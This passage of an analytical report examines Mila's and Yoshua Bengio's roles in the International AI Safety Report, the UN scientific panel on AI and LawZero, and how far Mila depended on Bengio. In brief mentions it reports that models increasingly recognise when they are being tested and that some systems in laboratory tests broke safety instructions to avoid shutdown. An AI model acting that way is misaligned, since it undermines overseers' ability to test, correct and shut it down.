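These rules reserve no place for Mila. Even Canada's seat on the first advisory panel went to Mona Nemer, the federal government's chief science advisor. Mila takes part through Bengio and some of the people who work with him.

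### Mila's part in the two editions

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) came out on 29 January 2025, two months before Bengio gave up the directorship. It was the work of 96 experts and followed an interim report of May 2024. The report covers the misuse of general-purpose AI, its malfunctions and its wider effects on society, including bias, privacy, copyright and the environment.

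The second edition, published on 3 February 2026, had more than 100 contributors and a narrower scope. Bengio and his co-authors concentrated on risks from the most capable systems and left several broader social questions to other bodies, including the new UN panel. One of their main findings was that safety testing had become less reliable because models more often recognised when they were being tested.

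The contributor lists show how Mila's part changed between the editions.

| Role | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Bengio (Université de Montréal, Mila) | Bengio (Université de Montréal, LawZero, Mila) |
| Scientific lead | Sören Mindermann (Mila) | No such post |
| Lead writers | Daniel Privitera (KIRA Center) | Stephen Clare (independent), Carina Prunkl (Inria) |
| Other writers from Mila | Danielle Goldfarb | Shalaleh Rismani |
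| Advisers to the chair | No such post | Mindermann (Mila), Privitera (KIRA Center) |
| Secretariat staff from the UK institute | 8 | 9 |
| Secretariat staff from Mila | 2 | 5 |

Mila lost its strongest scientific position apart from Bengio's. Mindermann had been scientific lead since the interim report, but for the second edition he advised the chair during the planning phase, from February to July 2025, and then became a consultant. His tie to Mila had also become unclear. Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) list him as "Independent" in their November update to the first edition, so his Mila affiliation in the 2026 edition may refer only to the planning phase.

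Mila still contributed some scientific work. Rismani, who had studied measures of AI ethics with AJung Moon, was one of four core writers of the second edition. Moon and Siva Reddy, two Mila professors who work on safety, reviewed it informally. But Rismani did not help lead the writing, as Mindermann had.

Mila's administrative role grew over the same period. In January 2025, it had two people in the secretariat, Jonathan Barry and Prud'homme. By October, when the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) appeared, it had five, including Barry and Prud'homme, and all five were still there for the second edition. Mila's press office handled media enquiries with the UK government's press office, according to the Office of the Chair's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

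At least one of the five, Cassidy MacNeil, works directly for Bengio. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026) lists MacNeil as senior assistant and operations lead of his office, with a Mila address. Some of Mila's larger contribution is therefore support for the chair, which Mila would have little reason to provide if the chair were someone else.

Mila has a smaller scientific role in the report than before, but a larger administrative one. It provides five people, more than a third of the secretariat, which is a substantial commitment. LawZero's role is closer to nominal. Bengio is the only contributor to the second edition who lists it as an affiliation, so the editorial work that left Mila did not move there.

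The handover at Mila is unlikely to have caused the change in lead writers, because the report has its own leadership and Mila's board has no say in its editorial posts. Bengio's own position is better evidence of this separation, since he remained the report's chair after Charlin replaced him as Mila's director, and only his titles changed.

Mila has sometimes blurred the difference between its role and Bengio's. In its autumn 2025 annual report, Mila claimed to have advanced the debate on AI governance "by chairing the inaugural International AI Safety Report", but Bengio chaired it, and Mila supplied some of the people who helped him. Mila's notice of the launch also described all 96 experts as nominees of governments and international organisations, but only the 33 members of the advisory panel were nominees, and the writers were independent of them.

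### The United Nations panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider subject than the safety report. It assesses the opportunities of AI as well as its risks, including its effects on health, jobs, human rights and children, but not its military uses. The UN General Assembly created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025 and chose its members in several steps, which the United Nations' *FAQ* describes:

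1. Anyone could apply between 25 September and 31 October 2025, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did.
2. Three UN bodies, including the cultural agency UNESCO, reviewed the applications.
3. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 candidates, with attention to expertise, region, gender and nominations from governments.
4. The General Assembly appointed them for three years.

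The UN General Assembly appointed the artificial intelligence panel on 12 February 2026, in a recorded vote that the United States had requested, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Panel members have to disclose their interests and may not take instructions from a government or anyone else, so Mila could not have sent a delegate.

At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, as their leaders. The United Nations' *Panel Members* describes Bengio as a professor at the Université de Montréal, co-president of LawZero and founder of Mila. The first two are current jobs, but he founded Mila in the past, so the UN gives Mila even less prominence than the safety report does.

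Several of Bengio's fellow members on the UN panel already knew him from work on the safety reports. Hoda Heidari had helped to write the first report, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers to both editions, and Balaraman Ravindran had been India's nominee to the first advisory panel. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, had been the UN's nominee. These working relationships may have helped Bengio's election. The two projects are connected through individual experts, none of whom represents Mila.

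### Who else from Mila contributed to the UN report?

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. It warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's abilities. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that some systems in laboratory tests had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Bengio has warned of the same danger since 2023, but in this report 40 experts from 37 countries broadly agreed to publish the warning.

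Mila wrote in its announcement that "several members of the Mila community" had contributed to the report, but named only Bengio. The UN's descriptions of the other 39 panel members do not mention Mila. The panel was supported by three drafting assistants from the United Nations University, nine rapporteurs from other parts of the UN, and a secretariat from the UN's office for digital technologies. The panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for contributions, but not Mila.

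Mila's claim could still be true, because the panel may consult outside experts informally, and Bengio probably discussed the drafts with colleagues and got help from his office. But such informal help would be a much smaller contribution than Mila makes to the safety report, where its staff and researchers appear by name.

### What Mila recommended for the panel

Mila's clearest institutional contribution came before the panel existed. In January 2025 it held a workshop and consulted experts on how the UN should design such a body, according to Mila's *AI Governance, Policy and Inclusion*. The resulting policy paper, of March 2025, dealt with three subjects:

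- **Scientific rigour.** Mila wanted governance structures that would protect the panel's scientific independence and its legitimacy.
- **Usefulness to policymakers.** The panel's work should help governments with the decisions they have to make.
- **Industry.** Mila asked the UN to moderate the participation of companies.

The UN's design is consistent with the first two. Members serve in a personal capacity, the UN does not review or approve their findings, and the panel presents its annual report at a meeting of governments on AI. It is hard to know how much credit Mila deserves for the design. The General Assembly settled it five months after the paper, but almost any adviser would have recommended independence and relevance. An advisory body that Guterres convened had also proposed a scientific panel in 2024.

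The UN was less restrictive about industry participation. At least five of the 40 members work for large companies: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. This may be compatible with Mila's advice to moderate industry participation, which doesn't require excluding companies. Company researchers know things about advanced AI that outsiders don't, and five members can't outvote 35. But the five also have an interest in how governments perceive the technology, so the disclosure rules have to work well.

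A week after the report's publication, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had left unresolved the basic question of how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. Independence was also central to Mila's advice, so their criticism suggests that the UN adopted the principle without doing enough to show how it works in practice.

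The question applies to Bengio as well as to company employees. Germany helped pay for the panel he co-chairs, and promised money to LawZero, which he leads, less than three months after the panel's preliminary report. There is no sign that this affected the panel's findings, which are close to what Bengio was saying long before. Still, a sceptical government could reasonably ask how the panel handles such overlaps. The panel could answer simply by publishing its members' declarations of interest.

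### Who pays for Bengio's public role?

The two assessments avoid recommending policies, but Bengio often recommends them when he speaks for himself. On 23 September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that governments should license the most advanced AI, as they do medicines and aircraft, and require developers to carry liability insurance. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and to deploy. He also proposed a shared mechanism for reporting AI incidents.

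Bengio did not mention Mila or LawZero in the speech, or commit either organisation to his proposals. Mila also gives practical support to his public speaking, though it does not necessarily agree with what he says. Bengio's website refers journalists to Mila's press office and gives the institute's building as his address.

Donors pay for at least some of this. In autumn 2025, Mila reported nearly C$2 million in donations for Bengio's "global leadership in AI safety, public policy, and risk mitigation". That would cover five salaries of C$100,000 for almost four years. Mila did not name the donors or explain how it would spend the money. Bengio's office and Mila's share of the safety report's secretariat would both fit the stated purpose.

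By Mila's account, these donors were supporting a particular person's public role, not AI safety at Mila in general. They presumably gave through Mila because it could receive the money and employ the staff. The annual report mentions no comparable donation for the international safety work of Larochelle, Pisano or Prud'homme.

Some of the donors may also have valued Mila's policy team, whose experience makes Bengio more effective, and they might continue to support it under another well-known scientist. The figure isn't enough to tell, because it probably covers months both before and after the handover, and Mila gives no breakdown. It does show that someone was willing to pay for Bengio's safety and policy work at Mila separately from the scientific directorship, which has no such purpose.

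### Mila's own diplomacy

Mila reported receiving over 30 "national and international delegations" between January and November 2025, including elected officials, think tanks, Canadian public servants and foreign executives. In the same report, it put the number of international delegations at about two a month, or roughly 22 over the eleven months, so perhaps a quarter of the groups were Canadian. Mila does not report how many came to discuss safety.

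The better-documented visits were mainly about business and technology policy. In November 2025 the King and Queen of Sweden came with a business delegation of more than 80 people, for what Mila called an "industry-driven visit". Sam Ramadori of LawZero was on the discussion panel, so safety may have come up, but the panel's subject was cooperation between Sweden and Canada.

Mila received delegations from Germany, the UK, Japan and South Korea (not a G7 member) from 8 to 10 December, the week of the G7 technology ministers' meeting in Montreal. Karsten Wildberger, who later announced Germany's support for LawZero, led the German group. Mila emphasised one G7 result, a guide to help small and medium-sized companies adopt AI. Canada's three national AI institutes had contributed to the guide through a joint report.

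Abroad, Pisano was Mila's main representative, though Bengio also travelled for the institute.

| Occasion in 2025 | Who took part for Mila | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore Conference on AI, April | Prud'homme | AI safety research |
| VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, June | Pisano, with a team of 12 from Mila | Trade and partnerships |
| Vatican working group | Pisano | AI and humanity |
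| World Meeting on Human Fraternity, Vatican, September | Bengio | Ethics and the risks of human-level AI |
| Visit to South Korea | Bengio | Research cooperation, especially in robotics |
| Mission to the United Arab Emirates with Prime Minister Mark Carney | A Mila delegation | Research partnerships |

Safety was the main subject in Singapore and one of the main subjects at Bengio's Vatican meeting. The South Korean visit was an exception to the usual division of labour, since Bengio was looking for robotics partners there. He still does some ordinary diplomacy for Mila.

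The mission to the Emirates led to a partnership with the Technology Innovation Institute, a research organisation in Abu Dhabi. Mila lists AI safety as one of five fields for joint work, after large language models, sustainable energy, robotics and quantum technologies, but has not yet described a safety project under the agreement. The agreement with Inria is also about research cooperation in general.

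Pisano's most direct role in AI safety is outside Mila's diplomacy. She sits on the board of LawZero, according to LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand*. The board's priorities for the coming year include fundraising, computing power and a larger international presence. Pisano can therefore influence how LawZero presents itself to governments, but as a board member she has to act for LawZero.

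### The policy fellowship and Prud'homme's team

Mila's AI Policy Fellowship, its most substantial international policy programme, gives it a way to influence debates that Bengio takes no part in. The fellowship began in August 2025 with 13 fellows from universities, companies, governments and civil society. Each spent six months on a project with Mila researchers, and together they were to hold more than 20 events for policymakers. Mila also organised a policy conference for the fellows.

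Some of the projects deal with safety. Maartje Nugteren, a policy specialist from Belgium, worked on gaps that appear in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, when several AI systems interact. Such interactions can cause harm that nobody would find by testing each system alone, and the UN panel later listed them as a possible source of new risks. Another project was about designing chatbots that are safer for young people's mental health, a subject close to that of the AI Safety Studio's first project.

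Other fellows worked on education or critical minerals, and the programme's first policy note was about quantum technology. Alesia Zhuk, a legal researcher from Spain, studied the use of AI in international courts with Catherine Régis and Charlin, Mila's former interim director. Régis also has a national post in AI safety research. Charlin thus had a small part in Mila's international policy work.

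Prud'homme is the closest thing Mila has to an institutional representative on AI safety. He worked in the secretariat for both editions of the safety report, went to the Singapore conference and opened Mila's policy conference. Unlike Bengio, he does all of this as a Mila executive. SCAI's *Benjamin PRUD'HOMME* (2025) describes his work as covering AI governance, public education, responsible AI and applied projects for social good, with a particular interest in human rights and the inclusion of marginalised groups. These mostly concern how societies use AI, and only partly the risk of losing control of it.

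Mila and CIFAR also run a programme that advises public bodies and civil society groups on AI policy. It had helped more than 20 organisations by autumn 2025. This work is useful, but most of it is less visible and more local than chairing a UN panel.

### Has Larochelle taken part?

There is no public evidence that Larochelle leads or regularly attends an international forum on AI safety. He is not a contributor to the 2026 safety report or a member of the UN panel. According to Mila's accounts of his first months, he discussed how to turn Canadian research into products at the ALL IN conference in September 2025, spoke at a gathering of scientists and investors in October, and in December had just returned from NeurIPS.

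He may have attended safety meetings that Mila did not publicise, because governments and research groups hold many of them in private and Mila doesn't publish a full list of its director's engagements. But a leading role would be hard to miss, and Mila would have good reason to announce it.

Larochelle's absence is less surprising because his duties concern Mila's research. Mila expects him to build "bridges for international scientific collaborations", and it already has a vice-president for policy. There was also no vacancy for him to fill, because Bengio continued to chair the safety report and was then elected at the UN. If Larochelle wanted a larger part in international safety work, the partnership with the Technology Innovation Institute would be an obvious opportunity, since it is a research partnership that already includes safety.

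## How far Mila depended on Bengio

Mila depended on Bengio for its place in international AI safety work and for some of its donations, but even in early 2025 most of the institute could have carried on without him. The handover ended its dependence on him as scientific director. It had much less effect on the other ways Mila depended on him, because he kept most of his other posts.

Key-person dependence is the degree to which an organisation would lose a function if one person became unavailable. One way to test for it is to ask what Mila would lose if Bengio had to stop all work without notice in December 2026.

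| Function | Who held it in early 2025 | Who holds it in December 2026 | What would stop without Bengio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of scientific director | Bengio | Larochelle | Nothing |
| Research direction | Bengio and the Scientific Council, with professors choosing their own subjects | Larochelle and the Council, with the same freedom for professors | Bengio's advice |
| Student supervision | Each professor, including Bengio | The same | Supervision for about five people who have no other supervisor |
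| Safety agenda | Bengio on loss of control; other professors on most other subjects | Bengio, now mainly through LawZero; Mila's professors and its AI Safety Studio | Mila's most influential voice on catastrophic risk, but few of its projects |
| Fundraising | Pisano for the institute; Bengio for gifts tied to his safety work | Pisano for Mila; Bengio and Ramadori for LawZero | Gifts for Bengio's public role |
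| International access | Bengio on safety; Pisano and Prud'homme for Mila itself | The same | Mila's link to the UN panel, and probably much of its part in the safety report |

If Bengio left Mila, Larochelle would still be director and the professors would continue their own projects, but Mila would lose an adviser whose duties it has never described.

### Bengio's students

In July 2025, Mila's *Yoshua Bengio* page listed 64 people under "Current Students", a heading that also covers collaborators and some alumni. They included 25 doctoral students and nine postdoctoral fellows. By November 2026, the page listed 27 people, including eight doctoral students and four postdoctoral fellows.

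Bengio seems to have lost two thirds of his doctoral students in 16 months, but part of the drop may come from a clean-up of Mila's list. The October 2025 version begins with almost the same entries as the 2026 one, so most of the drop may have happened within three months. That many doctoral students are unlikely to have finished in a single summer, so Mila may have removed people who had already left. Bengio may also have accepted fewer students while he was building LawZero, which would make part of the drop real.

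Seven of the 12 who remain also have another supervisor. Four of the eight doctoral students have a different professor as their principal supervisor, and a fifth has a co-supervisor. Two of the four postdocs also have a second supervisor. The other five people would need a new supervisor, which would be a serious problem for them, but all 12 make up only about 1% of Mila's student researchers.

### The safety agenda

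Most of Mila's safety research doesn't depend on Bengio, because other people lead it, but his authority would be harder to replace. Krueger works on a subject close to Bengio's main concern, but he has less influence over governments and donors. Larochelle has not taken a clear public position on catastrophic risk, and Prud'homme is responsible for policy, not technical research. Without Bengio, Mila would still have people studying loss of control, but nobody of similar standing to argue for giving the subject more attention at the institute.

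If Bengio became unavailable now, Mila would probably lose less safety research than it would have in early 2025, when his team was still a project inside the institute. At that time, Mila would have had to decide whether to continue the project, find it another leader or close it. LawZero's board would now make that decision.

### Money and international access

Mila does not need Bengio to negotiate most of its funding. Pisano spoke for the institute when the Quebec government granted it C$36 million in February 2026. In Mila's announcement, she talked about businesses, talent and responsible AI as a "competitive advantage", and did not mention Bengio or catastrophic risk. The grant was about 18 times as large as the gifts Mila had reported a few months earlier for Bengio's public role.

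Bengio's fame may still have helped Mila get funding. Governments began funding Mila when he was its director and best-known scientist, and he remained its adviser when Quebec made the grant. His absence might therefore weaken Mila's position over several funding rounds, even if no existing grant ended.

Mila can also form ordinary partnerships without Bengio. It published ten news items between 27 May and 29 June 2026, and another ten between 26 August and 10 November. About half of the 20 headlines announced partnerships, and none named Bengio. Mila did publicise his UN work in July, between those two periods. Pisano appears in Mila's photographs with the heads of Inria, DFKI and Mozilla.

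Safety diplomacy is different because Bengio's main posts belong to him personally. If he could no longer chair the International AI Safety Report, its backers would need a new chair, who might well prefer staff from another institution. Some of Mila's five members of the secretariat could stay because they have useful experience, but Mila has no obvious candidate for the chair.

### Has Mila's research held up?

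Institute-wide figures show no sign of a collapse. In October 2025, about six months after Bengio stepped down, Mila had 197 faculty members, up 24% from 159 a year earlier. It had welcomed 42 new members, so only about four can have left, if Mila counted the same way both times. The number of student researchers rose 6%, to 1,222.

These figures cover a period when Bengio was director for about half the time, and some of the new professors must have agreed to join before March. Mila's *Rapport d'impact 2025-2026* is the natural source for totals from the first full year after the handover. Conference papers offer a separate, rougher comparison:

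- **Before the handover.** Mila researchers had more than 180 papers at the main conferences of NeurIPS 2024, ICLR 2025 and ICML 2025, the three large annual machine learning meetings. That is an average of about 60 per conference. The authors submitted all of these papers while Bengio was director.
- **After the handover.** Mila counted over 80 papers at ICML 2026 and more than 90 at NeurIPS 2026, an average of about 85. The authors submitted these at least ten months after he had stepped down.

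The increase of about 40% per conference is weak evidence that Mila's research improved under Larochelle, because Mila had more professors by then and the conferences had also grown. The 2026 figures leave out ICLR, and Mila does not specify in its ICML headline whether the count includes workshop papers. Mila also seems to count papers generously. A paper probably qualifies even if only one of its authors belongs to the institute, and one paper in Mila's NeurIPS schedule has 23 authors.

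Mila's total number of articles is even harder to compare from year to year. An older Mila page gives "close to 300 scientific publications" for 2022-23, and Mila reported 725 peer-reviewed articles for 2024-25. But Mila also wrote that it used nearly 1,000 affiliated articles from 2023 to design Milabench, its test for processors. Output cannot plausibly have risen and fallen that much, so these counts must follow different rules.

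The number of professors has a similar problem. In April 2025, Mila's home page still referred to "over 140 professors", although Mila had reported 159 the previous autumn. The page may have been out of date. It may also have counted only professors at Mila's four main partner universities, because it mentioned the other four universities separately.

A doctorate usually takes four years or more, so students who joined under Bengio will write many of Mila's papers until the end of the decade. The 2026 publication counts would therefore hardly change even if Larochelle proved much better or worse than Bengio at attracting professors and students.

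### What happens when a leading scientist dies

*Superstar Extinction* (2010), by the economists Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, studied a more drastic kind of loss, the early and unexpected deaths of 112 eminent life scientists. It tracked their co-authors' publications before and after each death and compared them with those of similar researchers whose eminent co-authors were still alive. After a death, the co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover.

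A loss of that size among Bengio's collaborators would barely show in Mila's totals. If one in ten of Mila's researchers worked with him and each then published 8% less, the institute would publish 0.8% fewer articles, or about six fewer out of 725. Changes in the number of professors or in how Mila counts articles would easily hide the difference.

The economists also found that researchers lost more from having worked on similar ideas than from having worked in the same place. If this applies to AI, Bengio's absence would hurt LawZero's researchers more than most professors at Mila, even those in the same building.

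Bengio's change of post is a much weaker test of dependence than these deaths. An unexpected death removes a scientist's ideas, contacts and help with grants all at once. Bengio chose when to step down, Mila had an interim director ready, and his collaborators could still ask him for help. Mila could therefore still depend heavily on him even if its output did not fall.

### Why people still confuse Mila and LawZero

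On 10 November 2026, more than 17 months after LawZero's launch, the Canadian publication Be Giant ran *How to keep AI in check?*, an article about Scientist AI. Its subtitle contrasts the large companies' systems with an honest one that "Mila is building", but the text correctly names LawZero as the developer and Mila as its incubator. The article also says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

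The author, Jonathan Barry, shares a name with one of Mila's staff in the safety report's secretariat. If they are the same person, he knows the difference between Mila and LawZero very well. An editor may have written the subtitle, and Canadian readers know the name "Mila" better than "LawZero".

Mila benefits when readers mistakenly credit it with Scientist AI, a system it does not build. The mistake also makes Mila's reputation in AI safety look less dependent on Bengio than it is, since readers may attribute his work to the institute. If Scientist AI failed, the same mistake could hurt Mila's reputation. Mila's website still encourages the connection with Bengio by listing his name first among its three suggested search terms.

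### Four ways to read the handover

The handover of the directorship can fairly be called successful. Mila filled the post without a gap, kept almost all its professors and won new public money under Larochelle, although much of the growth began before he arrived. But Larochelle did not take over Bengio's safety research or international posts, and he has never had to run Mila's research without Bengio nearby.

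Mila and LawZero may instead have divided the work between them. Mila's safety researchers mostly study faults and misuse of current models, LawZero works on loss of control, and Pisano's seat on LawZero's board makes coordination easier. But neither organisation has published an agreement about who studies what, and Krueger's project on scheming and the AI Safety Studio's interest in alignment overlap with LawZero's subject. The division probably came more from individual researchers' choices than from a plan.

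Mila as a whole never depended on Bengio for most of its research. A less favourable view, that its dependence on him simply moved to LawZero, fits his own safety research very well, because he leads the same kind of work there. But some dependence remains at Mila, which still supports his public role and has staff in the secretariat of the report he chairs.

The change may also have been too partial to show how far Mila depended on Bengio. He kept his membership, his students and an advisory post at Mila, though there are small signs of greater distance. In July 2025, Mila's page about him placed him in its leadership team, but the 2026 version does not, and it lists far fewer students. Still, the handover showed only that Mila could find another director.

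So the last view is the most convincing for Mila, and the transfer of dependence best describes Bengio's own research. A stronger test would come if he left Mila's faculty or if someone else took over the safety report. If Mila then kept its staff in the secretariat and continued to attract safety researchers and donations, its standing in the field would clearly not depend on him.

### Could LawZero continue without Bengio?

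LawZero depends on Bengio more than Mila did in early 2025. Mila had about 160 professors with their own subjects and grants, so it could lose any one of them and still have a research programme. LawZero has one main programme, built on Bengio's methods.

LawZero could at least keep operating for a while without Bengio. Ramadori already runs it as co-president, and its *Team* page lists two senior directors in research, one of whom is Philippe Beaudoin. According to LawZero, Beaudoin co-founded the Montreal company Element AI in 2016 and later ran Waverly, a startup that used language and dialogue to improve social networks. He could probably keep the researchers working toward the products planned for 2027.

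Bengio has also written down much of his method, including in the safety case of July 2026, so other researchers can study and correct the argument without him.

But a paper can't cover every decision that comes up during development. If a trained model met most but not all of the conditions in the safety case, the team could weaken a condition, change the training method or give up on that version. Bengio is the natural person to decide. A successor might understand the mathematics equally well but have less authority with the team and the funders. The German and Canadian governments might hesitate before making later payments if Bengio were no longer there.

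LawZero has a board that could appoint a successor. In January 2026, LawZero (2026) announced six directors: Bengio, Pisano, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the former Rolls-Royce chief John Rose and the chair, Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation. Bengio is the only AI researcher among them, so without him the board would need outside advice to judge candidates. It should be able to get that advice, since LawZero's team page includes eight people with posts elsewhere, among them the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and professors at Stanford and Polytechnique Montréal. Pisano has also helped Mila through one change of scientific director.

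LawZero has shown no public sign of a succession plan for Bengio. In March 2026, it made its board and advisory council responsible for overseeing its "long-term capability", which could include planning for his absence. But neither that announcement nor the one in January names a deputy scientific director or explains how the board would choose a replacement. The board may have a private plan, as many organisations do, and Egon Zehnder, an executive recruitment firm, helped LawZero with its governance.

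LawZero could reduce the risk with fairly little effort by naming a scientist to stand in for Bengio if he became ill, and giving that person a visible part in major technical decisions now. The governments paying for its expansion have good reason to ask for this before LawZero grows much larger.
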